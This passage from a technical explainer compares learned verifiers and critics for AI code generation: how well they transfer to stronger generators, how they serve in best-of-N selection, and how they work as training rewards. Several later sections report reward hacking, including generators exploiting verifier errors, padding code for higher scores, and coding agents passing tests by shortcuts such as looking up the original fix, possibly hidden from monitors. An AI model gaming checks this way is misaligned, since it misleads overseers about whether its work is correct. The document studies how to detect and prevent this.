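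The weaker generators' datasets also contain fewer correct programs, but this is probably not the main reason for their poor results. The ranker trained on a quarter of each dataset scored 39.1% with only about 27,500 correct programs, while the one trained on GPT-J's dataset scored 28.3% with 20,000. Unlike GPT-J's dataset, the mixed set included programs from Codex.

### Why Aletheia's verifiers lost only five points

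Venkatkrishna and colleagues found much better transfer. They trained their verifiers on programs from four models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, then tested them on programs from larger models in the same families, with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Each verifier had to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five, as in training. The best 14-billion-parameter verifier was right on 88.0% of new lists from the smaller models and 83.7% of lists from the larger ones. Across twelve verifiers that differed in size and reasoning length, accuracy fell by an average of 5.2 percentage points.

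The larger models were only modestly better at coding than the smaller ones, leading by 5 to 13 points on BigCodeBench, a test of practical programming tasks. By contrast, Codex's success rate on APPS was more than seven times GPT-J's. The lists also left out the subtle mistakes that a better generator might make more often, because Venkatkrishna and colleagues required every wrong program to fail at least half of its tests. They did so to change the generator without changing the quality of the programs. Their result shows that verifiers can recognise a somewhat stronger model's obvious failures, but it doesn't contradict the finding that a stronger model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

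Some of the loss may come from the problems instead of the generators. The 3,000 lists from larger models cover only 151 problems, while the 3,000 from smaller models cover 456. The programs from larger models are also about a fifth longer. With so few problems, the real uncertainty is greater than the published margin of about half a point, which is calculated as if each list were independent.

Longer reasoning seems to help the largest verifier transfer to programs from a stronger generator. Among the 14-billion-parameter verifiers, the loss was 4.4 points for the one trained with up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning, compared with 8.3 to 8.5 points for those trained with short explanations or with up to 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. The verifier trained with up to 16,384 tokens also ranked whole lists by pass rate equally well on both sets, with a rank correlation of 60 (out of 100). The pattern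 doesn't hold for the smaller verifiers. At 7 billion parameters, the loss was 4.5 points with 4,096 tokens and 7.5 with 16,384.

A verifier that works through what a program does should depend less on the generator's style than one that scores the text in a single pass. This may partly explain why Aletheia's verifiers transferred better than CodeRanker, which has 125 million parameters and writes no reasoning, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

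### How the success rate affects the comparison

Aletheia's lists always contain exactly one correct program, so a better generator doesn't make the choice any easier. In ordinary best-of-N selection it does. Orlanski and colleagues trained verifiers on contest programs from a Qwen generator with 7 billion parameters, then used them to choose among 64 programs from Qwen generators of five sizes. These are the percentages of problems solved, with the full test suite as the upper limit:

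| Generator's parameters | Full tests | 1.5-billion verifier | Share of the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 2.16% | 0.61% | 28% |
| 1.5 billion | 7.83% | 2.62% | 33% |
| 3 billion | 14.92% | 5.76% | 39% |
| 7 billion (training data) | 20.69% | 6.34% | 31% |
| 14 billion | 31.98% | 12.86% | 40% |

The verifier solved twice as many problems with the 14-billion-parameter generator as with the one it had trained on, and came closer to the upper limit set by choosing programs with the full tests. Coming closer to the limit does not by itself show that the verifier transfers well, because a random pick can also come closer when the generator is stronger. If a generator solves a problem 2% of the time, at least one of 64 programs is correct with a probability of 73%, so a random pick reaches 3% of the upper limit. If the generator solves the problem 20% of the time, at least one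 program is almost always correct, and a random pick reaches 20% of the upper limit.

The verifier came closer to the limit with the 3-billion-parameter generator than with the stronger 7-billion one, and the smaller verifier, with 500 million parameters, showed the same dip. Differences in success rate alone can't explain this, because they would lead to a steady rise. One possible reason is that the 7-billion generator has more problems it solves only once or twice in 64 attempts, where the tests find the correct program but a verifier usually doesn't. Publishing the results of a random pick for each generator would show how much the verifier adds. All the generators and verifiers were Qwen models, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to another family.

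The ceiling formula for best-of-N shows how good selection can coexist with poor detection. For a verifier that accepts every correct program, it can be written in terms of odds:

odds that the chosen program is correct = odds that a random program is correct / α,

where α is the share of wrong programs that the verifier accepts. If a better generator doubles the odds of success and its mistakes also double α, the chosen program is just as likely to be correct as before.

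Qwen2.5's rejection rates in the maths example correspond to an α of 0.32 for the weaker generator and 0.83 for the stronger one. The success rates below are invented.

| Success rate | α | Chosen answer correct | Gain over a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.32 | 57% | 27 points |
| 53% | 0.83 | 58% | 5 points |
| 80% | 0.83 | 83% | 3 points |

The verifier becomes nearly useless on programs from the stronger generator, because it picks correct programs barely more often than random choice would. Judged only by its share of correct choices, it would appear to transfer well.

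Zhou and colleagues saw this in practice when they used GPT-4o as the verifier, discarded the answers it rejected, and measured how many of the rest were correct. Weak and medium generators gained most. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Google's Gemma2-27B led the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points before verification and 2.5 points after. Neither GPT-4o nor a 7-billion-parameter verifier added more than about 10 points for strong generators at any level of difficulty.

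A higher success rate doesn't necessarily make it easier to pick a correct program if the programs also become more alike. Lowering Codex's temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 raised its success rate on MBPP from 36.4% to 47.2%, but CodeRanker went from improving the result by 5.4 points to worsening it by 0.4. On HumanEval, the same temperature change increased CodeRanker's gain from 6.0 points to 7.5. The generator and the ranker were the same throughout, so a verifier's contribution can change even when the mistakes don't come from a better model.

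### Critics that advise a stronger generator

A critic's advice can help a generator that is better than the critic at writing code. Xie and colleagues trained their CTRL critic by rewarding critiques that led a Qwen coding model to a correct program, and then used it to advise GPT-4o. The results on CodeContests were:

| | Qwen coding model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without feedback | 7.9% | 20.6% |
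| Solved after one critique | 11.8% | 23.0% |
| Solved after five critiques | 16.2% | 25.5% |
| Wrong programs repaired by one critique | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| Correct programs broken by one critique | 10.8% | 12.4% |

The last two rows are shares of the wrong and correct programs respectively, calculated from the published results. One critique added 3.9 points for the Qwen model and 2.4 for GPT-4o. The critic repaired and broke programs at similar rates for both, so GPT-4o gained less mainly because it had more correct programs to break, not because the advice transferred poorly.

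Simply asking GPT-4o to revise its work doesn't explain the gain. It solved 20.2% of the problems with advice from the untrained Qwen model and 21.0% with its own advice.

The result was worse on LiveCodeBench. The trained critic raised GPT-4o's score from 32.3% to 33.4%, but the untrained one raised it to 35.4%. With the Qwen model as the generator, the score was 33.2% with the trained critic and 32.1% with the untrained one. A difference in strength is unlikely to explain why training made the critic better at advising the Qwen model but worse at advising GPT-4o, because the two generators were within two points of each other on this benchmark before any feedback. The critic may have learned which kinds of advice the Qwen model could follow.

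In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter critic on work by two coding agents. Every five or ten steps, the critic points out serious errors and suggests a direction without writing any code. It raised the scores of six larger agents by 5.6 to 16.0 points on the 500 software issues that Shum and colleagues used for SWE-RM. Five of the six agents had supplied none of its training data.

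The critic was trained on advice written by Claude Opus 4.6 rather than on test results, and it never had to judge whether the finished work was correct. Agents near the step limit were also reminded to submit what they had, which can raise scores without any insight into the code. Comparing the critic with its untrained version partly controls for this effect. Training on Claude's advice raised scores by 1.2 to 14.4 points over the untrained version, depending on the agent, and further training on pairs of good and bad advice added 0.6 to 5.0 points.

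General advice such as "you are repeating a failed command" should help many agents, just as crash detection worked for all of CodeRanker's generators. Neither study of advice shows that a verifier trained on one generator's failures can distinguish correct from wrong programs written by a stronger generator.

### Mixing data from several generators

In the CodeRanker comparison, pooling all the data gave the best results overall. On Codex's programs, the pooled ranker was correct on about 16 more of the 600 problems than the ranker trained on Codex data alone. Most of the extra programs came from models far weaker than Codex and were almost useless as training data on their own. They probably helped by adding variety, although the pooled set was also almost four times as large.

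The ranker trained on a quarter of each dataset came within half a point of the ranker trained on all the Codex data. For someone with a new generator and a small budget, this suggests keeping the old training data and adding a moderate number of programs from the new generator, instead of starting again. But Inala and colleagues didn't train a ranker on a quarter of the Codex data alone, so the weaker generators' programs may have contributed little.

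Shum and colleagues made a similar comparison for coding agents, training verifiers on runs from the Qwen agent under test (on-policy data), runs from Claude Sonnet 4 (off-policy data), and a mixture of the two.

| Training data | AUC, Flash | ECE, Flash | Best-of-32, Flash | AUC, Max | ECE, Max | Best-of-32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6% | 0.727 | 0.067 | 71.0% |
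| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2% | 0.728 | 0.145 | 70.6% |
| Mixture | 0.804 | 0.033 | 59.6% | 0.751 | 0.082 | 70.2% |

Training on another model's runs lowered best-of-32 by only 0.4 points for each agent, or two issues out of 500. The verifier trained on the mixture had the best AUC for both agents and by far the best calibration for Flash, but it was the worst of the three at choosing a run for Max. Shum and colleagues conclude that mixing gives the best balance. They don't say whether the three training sets were the same size, so some of the mixture's advantage may come from having more data.

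In CodeRanker, Codex's own data improved selection by 13.6 points and GPT-J's by only 2.3. In SWE-RM, by contrast, Claude's runs were nearly as good as the Qwen agents' own. One possible explanation is that Claude Sonnet 4 is a strong agent, so its failures probably resemble those of Flash and Max more than GPT-J's resemble Codex's. Another is that SWE-RM's verifier is a 30-billion-parameter model that had already learned a lot about code. Either explanation would mean that data from another generator is safest when that generator is of similar or greater strength.

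For Flash, the choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of agent. Verifiers that were each trained on one collection of software tasks had AUCs from 0.776 to 0.814, a range about five times as wide as the AUC gap between Flash's data and Claude's.

Max solves more issues than Flash, and its runs were harder to judge. In all 18 comparisons published by Shum and colleagues, the same kind of verifier had an AUC 0.015 to 0.058 lower on Max than on Flash. This fits the idea that stronger agents make less obvious mistakes. But SWE-RM and two older verifiers had even lower AUCs on a third agent, OpenHands-LM-32B, which solved the fewest issues. SWE-RM scored 0.748 on it, compared with 0.783 on Flash and 0.768 on Max. Other factors besides an agent's strength therefore make its work hard to judge. SWE-RM was not trained on any runs from OpenHands-LM-32B, and these pooled AUCs also partly reflect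 how hard the issues are.

### From benchmarks to real use

A verifier trained on benchmark problems may fail in ordinary software work even if the generator stays the same. In March 2026, OpenHands, a company that develops an open-source coding agent, reported in *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* that critics trained only on benchmark runs predicted real outcomes no better than chance. The report draws on experiments in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026).

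Wang and colleagues collected about 38,000 conversations between users and the agent and divided them into roughly 152,000 segments, each starting with a user's request. They had no tests to run, so they took labels from what later happened to the code. One label recorded whether the project accepted (merged) the proposed change. The other, code survival, was the share of the agent's lines that remained in the final version. Only 6% of the segments had the first label, and 4% had the second.

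Because labels were so scarce, they also had OpenAI's o3 mark 24 features of each piece of work, such as insufficient testing, misunderstanding the request or a frustrated user. Some critics learned to predict these features as well as the outcome. The table gives their AUCs on about 1,500 new pieces of work with merge labels and 1,100 with survival labels.

| Training | Predicting merges | Predicting survival |
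|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real outcomes added | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real outcomes and the 24 features added | 0.58 | 0.69 |

With samples of this size, 0.48 is indistinguishable from guessing and 0.45 is probably slightly worse. The amount of data doesn't explain the failure. The benchmark-only critic trained on 4,238 labelled runs, and adding 4,266 pieces of real work with survival labels was enough to raise the AUC to 0.65.

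This drop reflects differences in the requests, the length of the work, and the outcome, since a merge is not the same as a passed test. A reviewer may reject working code because the project no longer needs it, or accept code with a bug. Features of the agent's behaviour that strongly predicted failed tests were only weakly related to merges and survival. The result gives reason to doubt that a benchmark-trained verifier can predict what users will keep, but it doesn't show that such a verifier misjudges whether real code works.

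OpenHands also describes code survival as a better training signal than merges, citing AUCs of 0.69 and 0.58, but those figures come from the critics that also learned the 24 features. Without the features, the AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.64, and each critic was predicting a different outcome.

Wang and colleagues also ran one of the few tests on recent commercial generators. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the 500 software issues four times, and the researchers kept only the issues with both successful and failed runs. The table shows how many points each critic gained or lost relative to a random choice.

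| Training | Sonnet, best of 4 | Opus, best of 4 | Both, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Survival labels added | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Survival labels and the 24 features added | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |

Without the 24 features, the critics improved results with Sonnet and worsened them with Opus. Wang and colleagues think that a critic trained on outcomes alone can rely on cues specific to one model, while a feature such as an incomplete change means the same thing whichever model made it. This explanation is sensible and suggests a use for detailed labels beyond those of CodeRanker. But the comparison for each model covers at most 148 issues, so a gain of 2.6 points is no more than four issues and could easily be chance. The losses of eight or nine points are less likely to be chance.

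The 15.9-point gain on the combined runs also needs caution, because it is far larger than the same critic's gain on either model alone. Choosing from eight runs offers more room for improvement than choosing from four, but the critic could also gain by recognising which model produced a run and preferring the better model. Counting how often the critic chose Opus over Sonnet would show whether this happened.

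Both Claude models date from late 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. There seems to be no published test of a verifier trained on execution labels on programs from the leading generators of late 2026.

### A test that separates the effects

A clearer test would give the verifier the same mix of programs from each generator. Researchers with an old generator and a stronger new one could run this test as follows.

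1. **Sample both generators on the same problems.** Keep only problems on which each one writes both correct and wrong programs, and set some of them aside for testing.
2. **Check the labels with a second, independent test suite.** The new generator's failures need this most.
3. **Build matched lists.** For each test problem and generator, draw two correct programs, three that fail at least half of their tests, and three near-misses that pass at least 70%. A random pick is then right 25% of the time for both generators. Format all the programs in the same way.
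4. **Train two copies of the same verifier.** One learns from the old generator's programs and the other from the new one's, with equal numbers of correct programs, easy failures and near-misses from the same training problems.
5. **Test both verifiers on both sets of lists.**

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Verifier's training data | Old generator's lists | New generator's lists |
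|---|---|---|
| Old generator | 72% | 58% |
| New generator | 64% | 66% |

The old verifier scores 14 points lower on lists of programs from the new generator than on lists from the old one. A verifier trained on the new generator's programs gets 66% on the same new lists, 8 points more than the old verifier, so training on new data would recover 8 of the 14 points. The other 6 points remain even with the right training data, because the new generator's mistakes are harder to spot. Training a third verifier on half of each dataset would show whether mixing recovers the 8 points with half as much new data.

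With 500 test problems, chance would shift the difference between two of these results by about three points, so the test could detect a gap of 8 points but might miss one of 4. Comparing the verifiers problem by problem would make the test more precise. Finding enough failures from the new generator takes the most effort. If the generator solves a problem 95% of the time and a third of its failures are near-misses, collecting three near-misses takes about 180 programs on average.

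Matched lists measure how well the verifier distinguishes correct programs from failing ones, but users will get the new generator's programs in their natural proportions. Running the old verifier on unselected samples from both generators and measuring its gain over a random pick would show whether it is still worth using after the upgrade.

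## Using the verifier to select programs and as a training reward

Best-of-N selection uses each score once and leaves the generator unchanged, while reinforcement learning uses the scores as rewards to update the generator over hundreds of steps. Verifier errors that rarely affect a choice among eight programs can therefore ruin a training run.

### Filtering with a few tests before ranking

Some of the wrong programs that a verifier scores highest would fail a single test, such as those with `/` in place of `//`. Orlanski and colleagues therefore filter the programs before ranking them:

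1. The generator writes 128 programs for a problem.
2. They run each program on the first ten tests, with a limit of three seconds, and drop those that fail.
3. The verifier scores the survivors, and they keep the one with the highest score.

The table shows how often each method chose a correct program from 64 candidates, and how many programs it processed per second. The verifier has 1.5 billion parameters. The "vote" row gives the results of choosing the most common program among the surviving programs.

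| Method | Contest problems | Per second | HumanEval | Per second | MBPP | Per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 6.3% | 23 | 81.4% | 64 | 69.7% | 133 |
| Ten tests, then vote | 17.1% | 121 | 92.5% | 651 | 86.1% | 345 |
| Ten tests, then verifier | 18.1% | 66 | 90.1% | 73 | 86.6% | 121 |
| Full tests | 20.7% | 3 | 96.0% | 22 | 90.0% | 15 |

Orlanski and colleagues report that filtering and ranking had 11.64 times higher throughput than full testing, with a relative loss in accuracy of 8.26%. Both figures are averages over these three benchmarks and two sizes of verifier. On contest problems, the verifier in the table was 22 times as fast as full testing, but accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points, or about 13% of the problems that full testing solved. At cloud prices from January 2026, processing 100,000 contest programs cost $28 with full tests, $1.30 to $2.40 with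 a filter and a verifier, and under $0.70 with a filter and a vote.

Most of the accuracy comes from the tests. Among programs that pass ten tests, choosing with the verifier beats a simple vote by one point on contest problems and half a point on MBPP. On HumanEval, the verifier does worse than the vote and runs at a ninth of the speed. If ten reliable tests are available and run quickly, a verifier is hardly worth adding. It was more useful with a stronger generator, which probably leaves more passing programs to choose from. With the 14-billion-parameter generator, it beat the vote on contest problems by 2.3 points after ten tests and by 2.8 points after one. A verifier also makes sense when each test run requires slow setup, such as starting a container and installing a project's dependencies.

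Where a full test suite exists, it might be better to run the remaining tests only on the programs that pass the first ten. This would be as accurate as full testing, because a program that fails any of the first ten tests can't pass the whole suite. If 13 of 128 contest programs survive and take no longer to test than the average program, this method would process about 23 programs per second, roughly eight times as many as full testing. Orlanski and colleagues suggest this method as future work.

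### Selecting without existing tests

When no tests exist, a model can write some. In CURE, the generator writes its own tests and keeps the program that passes the most. Zhu and colleagues compared CURE with CodeScaler on 467 CodeForces problems, using eight programs and eight generated tests for each. CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds per problem and CURE took 3.20. Writing the tests took about two thirds of CURE's time, but running them still took 1.1 seconds per problem, over three times as long as scoring with CodeScaler. These times leave out writing the eight programs, which both methods require, so CURE's total time is less than ten times CodeScaler's.

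Zhu and colleagues describe CodeScaler and CURE as comparable in accuracy. On LiveCodeBench, CURE chose a correct program for 43.6% of problems. CodeScaler did so for 41.3% in a separate comparison, so it may be slightly less accurate there. CodeScaler did better than two other learned verifiers. It averaged 42.9% over four benchmarks in one of their tables and 44.2% in another, compared with 41.2% for Skywork, the general-purpose reward model that CodeScaler started from, and 40.5% for AceCodeRM, the verifier that Zeng and colleagues trained.

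Generated tests are less reliable for whole software projects. Shum and colleagues tried Agentless, which writes tests to reproduce the reported bug and ranks attempts by the results. With 32 attempts per issue, it solved 52.6% of issues with Qwen3-Coder-Flash, one percentage point more than a single attempt, and 65.0% with Qwen3-Coder-Max, two points fewer than a single attempt. SWE-RM reached 62.0% with Flash and 74.6% with Max.

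SWE-RM needs a context window long enough to hold an agent's whole run. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of Max's runs, and selection solved 67.4% of issues, barely more than a single attempt. With 256,000 tokens, it could score every run, and selection solved 74.4%. The amount of training data also matters, since verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 runs sometimes chose worse as the number of attempts grew. The maths verifier of Cobbe and colleagues did the same when choosing among very many solutions.

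### How training exploits a verifier's mistakes

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring programs more common, including any kind of wrong program that the verifier overrates. This problem is known as reward hacking. Its typical sign, according to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), is that the average reward rises while performance on the intended task falls.

GRPO can magnify very small errors in the verifier's scores. Suppose three programs for an easy problem are all correct, and the verifier scores them 10.9, 11.0 and 11.1. Tests would give all three a reward of 1, so the model would learn nothing from the group. With the verifier's scores, their advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Training favours whatever raised the third score by 0.1, which could be a cleaner algorithm or just a longer comment. The same thing happens when every program is wrong, but the verifier can also be most useful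 there, because it can score a near-miss above a crash.

### CodeScaler as the reward

Zhu and colleagues added three safeguards before using CodeScaler as a reward. The first is a syntax check, which accepts a response only if it contains a single block of code that a parser can read.

The second changes the scale of the scores. Scores from a pairwise verifier have no natural zero, so a valid but poor program could score −3, which is less than the reward of 0 for invalid code. Zhu and colleagues give invalid code 0 and valid code a reward of ln(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive, where z is the verifier's score. Scores of 2, 1 and −3 become 2.13, 1.31 and 0.05.

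The third safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which some recent training methods leave out.

Valid syntax is a useful condition for reward but a poor reward on its own. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewarded the code model DiffuCoder solely for producing code that parsed. It then solved 7.3% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 14.9% when rewarded for passing tests.

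Zhu and colleagues trained two generators on the DeepCoder problems with different rewards. These are the average percentages of correct programs on four benchmarks:

| Source of the reward | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Skywork | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCodeRM | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| Tests | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

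CodeScaler was the only learned reward that beat the tests. It also beat the synthetic tests of KodCode and rStarCoder by 0.6 to 2.2 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute the improvement to CodeScaler's finer scores.

Tests are still needed, because CodeScaler learned from test results. For the smaller generator, those results came from an earlier training run of the same model on the same problems. The result for the 14-billion-parameter generator is more impressive, because CodeScaler hadn't trained on that model's programs.

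CodeScaler can also supply rewards for problems that have no tests. Zhu and colleagues added 20,000 such problems to the 24,000 in DeepCoder and trained the smaller generator again. Its average rose from 38.56 to 39.60. Of the 14.64-point gain they report over the untrained model, 13.6 points came from the original problems.

The other two reward models did badly in this larger run. Training with Skywork collapsed as responses became extremely long and scores dropped, while performance with AceCodeRM declined throughout. Skywork's collapse doesn't look like reward hacking, which would have raised the scores, so it may have been ordinary instability.

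The safeguards explain only part of CodeScaler's advantage. Adding the syntax check and the new scale to Skywork raised the smaller generator's average on the DeepCoder problems from 29.3 to 32.0. Replacing Skywork with CodeScaler added another 6.6 points.

### Good at selecting, poor as a reward

Zhu and colleagues also trained smaller versions of CodeScaler. The best verifier for selecting programs was also the best reward, but the other four show how little the two abilities have to agree:

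| Verifier | Best-of-8 selection | Generator after training |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion | 41.17 | 29.33 |
| AceCodeRM, 7 billion | 40.48 | 33.19 |
| CodeScaler, 1.7 billion | 38.16 | 35.40 |
| CodeScaler, 4 billion | 39.82 | 37.20 |
| CodeScaler, 8 billion | 44.15 | 38.56 |

Skywork scores three points higher than the smallest CodeScaler at selecting programs, but the generator trained with Skywork as its reward scores six points lower than the one trained with that CodeScaler. Even with the two safeguards, the generator trained with Skywork scores 3.4 points lower.

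The same mismatch appeared in the two early versions of SWE-RM that were about equally good at selection, one of which made training collapse. To find out why, Shum and colleagues looked at the scores for 32 attempts at each of eight issues. The verifier that worked as a reward mostly scored successful attempts high and failed ones low, while the other often did the reverse. Selection still works as long as a successful attempt gets the highest score, but reinforcement learning uses every score.

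Shum and colleagues blame both the second verifier's lower AUC and its poorer calibration. The lower AUC seems the more likely cause. Their training algorithm, GSPO, compares the scores of attempts at the same issue, as GRPO does, so an error that raises all the scores equally cancels out. Poor calibration harms training only if the errors differ between those attempts.

For the final SWE-RM, they combined the verifier's score s, which lies between 0 and 1, with the test results:

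- A run that resolves the issue earns 1 + s.
- An unfinished run earns −0.5 + s.
- Any other run earns s.

A successful run therefore always receives at least as much reward as a failed one, however wrong the verifier is. The verifier's score mostly ranks runs with the same outcome.

With this combined reward, the generator solved 54.8% of the 500 software issues in one attempt, compared with 51.8% when the reward came from tests alone. With SWE-RM alone, the generator learned quickly at first but levelled off at a lower result. The table shows the percentages solved on four other benchmarks:

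| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The combined reward came first on all five benchmarks, though its lead is small and Shum and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. The poorly calibrated verifier hurt results far more than a good one improved them.

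*RLAC* (2025) reports another case in which a learned reward lowered scores. After training with AceCodeRM as the reward, a Qwen coding model fell from 91.5% to 89.0% on HumanEval, a loss of about four exercises out of 164, though its average over all the benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 55.3. The harm was clearer for the base version of the same model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Its average fell from 50.8 to 49.1, while training with rewards from tests raised it to 52.3. *RLAC* attributes the loss to reward hacking, but final scores alone can't distinguish that from a reward that was inaccurate from the start.

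### Retraining on the generator's current failures

Training a generator against a fixed verifier reduces the mistakes that the verifier scores low but not the ones it scores high, so the verifier misses a growing share of the generator's failures. Retraining the verifier on recent failures should counter this.

*RLAC* compared a frozen critic with a retrained one. The critic proposes a test the program might fail, and a separate check confirms or rejects the proposal. Over three rounds, the share of proposals that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% with the frozen critic but stayed above 39% with the retrained one. Generator quality can't explain the difference. A better generator leaves fewer errors to find, and the generator trained against the retrained critic ended up slightly better (93.3% on HumanEval, compared with 92.1%).

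Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained a single model both to write programs and to compare pairs of them. During training, it wrote four programs and four comparisons for each problem. With one attempt per problem, it solved 8.7 percentage points more CodeContests problems than a model trained by writing eight programs and no comparisons, and just under three points more on each of two versions of LiveCodeBench. Training the comparisons on programs collected before reinforcement learning began gave worse results on all three benchmarks than using programs the model wrote during it.

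Joint training can fail in new ways. Singh and colleagues found that the model could settle on scoring every program 0.5, which was never badly wrong. They stopped this by rewarding a score only if it was within 0.2 of the true value, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. This rule pushes scores towards the extremes, so they no longer reflect uncertainty. The model could also drift towards writing empty programs, which are easy to judge as wrong. They prevented this by using only pairs with at least one correct program.

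### ExecuCritic: training the generator and critic together

Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, keep the two roles more separate. They freeze a language model and add two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. One adapter is for writing programs and the other for judging them. Training repeats these steps:

1. The generator writes eight programs for a problem, and the tests label each one.
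2. The critic writes a short diagnosis of each program, then gives a probability that it passes.
3. The critic's adapter trains on the new labels. Its loss favours correct verdicts, scores at least 0.2 higher for passing programs than for failing ones, and the right diagnosis of each failure.
4. The generator's adapter trains on the test results together with the critic's scores from step 2.

The generator's advantage for each program is

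A + 0.5 × ρ × S.

A is the usual GRPO advantage, computed from the test results, and S is the same calculation applied to the critic's scores. The calibration term, ρ, is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results for that group of programs. Despite its name, it measures how well the critic ranks the programs, not whether its probabilities are accurate.

The table applies the formula, with invented scores, to four attempts at the perfect-square problem: Program A, which is correct; B, a near miss; C, which crashes; and D, which fails every test.

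| Program | Advantage from tests | Score from a good critic | Combined advantage | Score from a worse critic | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.73 | 0.9 | 2.22 | 0.7 | 1.81 |
| B | −0.58 | 0.7 | −0.33 | 0.9 | −0.41 |
| C | −0.58 | 0.1 | −1.07 | 0.1 | −0.74 |
| D | −0.58 | 0.3 | −0.82 | 0.3 | −0.66 |

The good critic has a ρ of 0.77, and training discourages C three times as strongly as B. The worse critic ranks B above A, which cuts ρ to 0.26. Its influence is therefore only a third of the good critic's, and training still discourages B. But if every program in a group fails, the correlation can't be calculated, so the critic presumably has no effect. With this safeguard, training therefore loses the help that a verifier could provide on the hardest problems.

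After training, the generator writes eight programs and the critic picks three to test. If all three fail, the generator tries again using the critic's diagnosis, for up to three rounds. The results below are the percentages of problems that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model solved on six programming benchmarks and on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software issues.

| Version | Six benchmarks | SWE-bench Lite |
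|---|---|---|
| Trained on tests alone | 44.9 | 14.6 |
| ExecuCritic | 48.3 | 18.3 |
| Only one round after training | 46.9 | 16.8 |
| Critic trained first, then the generator | 46.2 | 15.9 |
| ρ fixed at 1 | 46.0 | 15.8 |
| No critic scores in the generator's training | 45.2 | 15.0 |

Training the two together added about two points over training the critic first. Letting ρ vary added about as much. Extra rounds after training account for 1.4 points of the 3.4-point gain over tests alone. Cao and He don't say which tests these rounds use. If the rounds use the benchmark's own tests, a solved problem may have taken up to nine tested attempts, and the scores aren't comparable with single-attempt results elsewhere.

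ExecuCritic matched the final score of training on tests alone in about 60% of the steps, with eight programs per problem instead of 16, so it needed about 30% as many test runs. After training, it used 10.7 test runs per solved software task instead of 18.6. Writing the diagnoses also takes compute, but Cao and He don't report how much. The method needs tests for every training problem.

The paper reports an AUC of 0.728 for the critic itself and a rank correlation of 0.71 between its scores and test results. These figures are hard to reconcile, because with pass-or-fail results and no tied scores, that AUC allows a correlation of at most about 0.39. The paper gives the same AUC for a different task, choosing which generated tests to trust, so one of the figures may be in the wrong place.

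### Warning signs during training

**The verifier's score can rise while test results stall.** Catching this requires a set of problems with reliable tests that are not used in the reward. Even rewards from tests can mislead. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that its coding agents sometimes passed the tests by a shortcut, such as looking up the original fix online. After ordinary training, 68.8% of runs on three benchmarks passed, but only 40.2% passed without a suspected shortcut. After training with a penalty for shortcuts, 61.1% passed, nearly all of them without a suspected shortcut. Selecting by pass rate alone would have favored the first model. However, the same kind of monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so it could have missed shortcuts that the second model had learned to hide.

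A more sensitive check is to examine only what the verifier has recently begun to approve. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for medical answers, using a panel of stronger judges. When a weak verifier supplied the reward, the panel rejected about 39% of the newly approved rubric points early in training, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end. With a stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%. For code, tests can replace the panel.

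**Programs keep getting longer.** When the Qwen Team rewarded web pages using a judge given only code and screenshots, the generator raised its score by writing more and more code. Length stayed stable with a judge that also used recordings of the page in operation. Longer programs can be better, so it helps to check whether the verifier scores longer programs higher among those that fail their tests. If it does, training will probably make programs longer without improving them.

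**AUC falls on fresh rollouts.** Zhu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.879 for CodeScaler on rollouts from a training run, but a decline near the end of a run may not show in a single figure for the whole run. It is safer to run the tests on a new sample of rollouts every few dozen steps and calculate the AUC within each problem. With 200 correct and 200 wrong programs, a drop of less than about 0.05 between two checks may be due to chance.

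A larger drop can mean that the verifier is out of date or that the generator's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Comparing the verifier with a copy trained on fresh programs shows which is the cause, as it does after a change of generator. A copy that does clearly better should replace the old verifier. If the copy does no better, more of the reward should come from tests.
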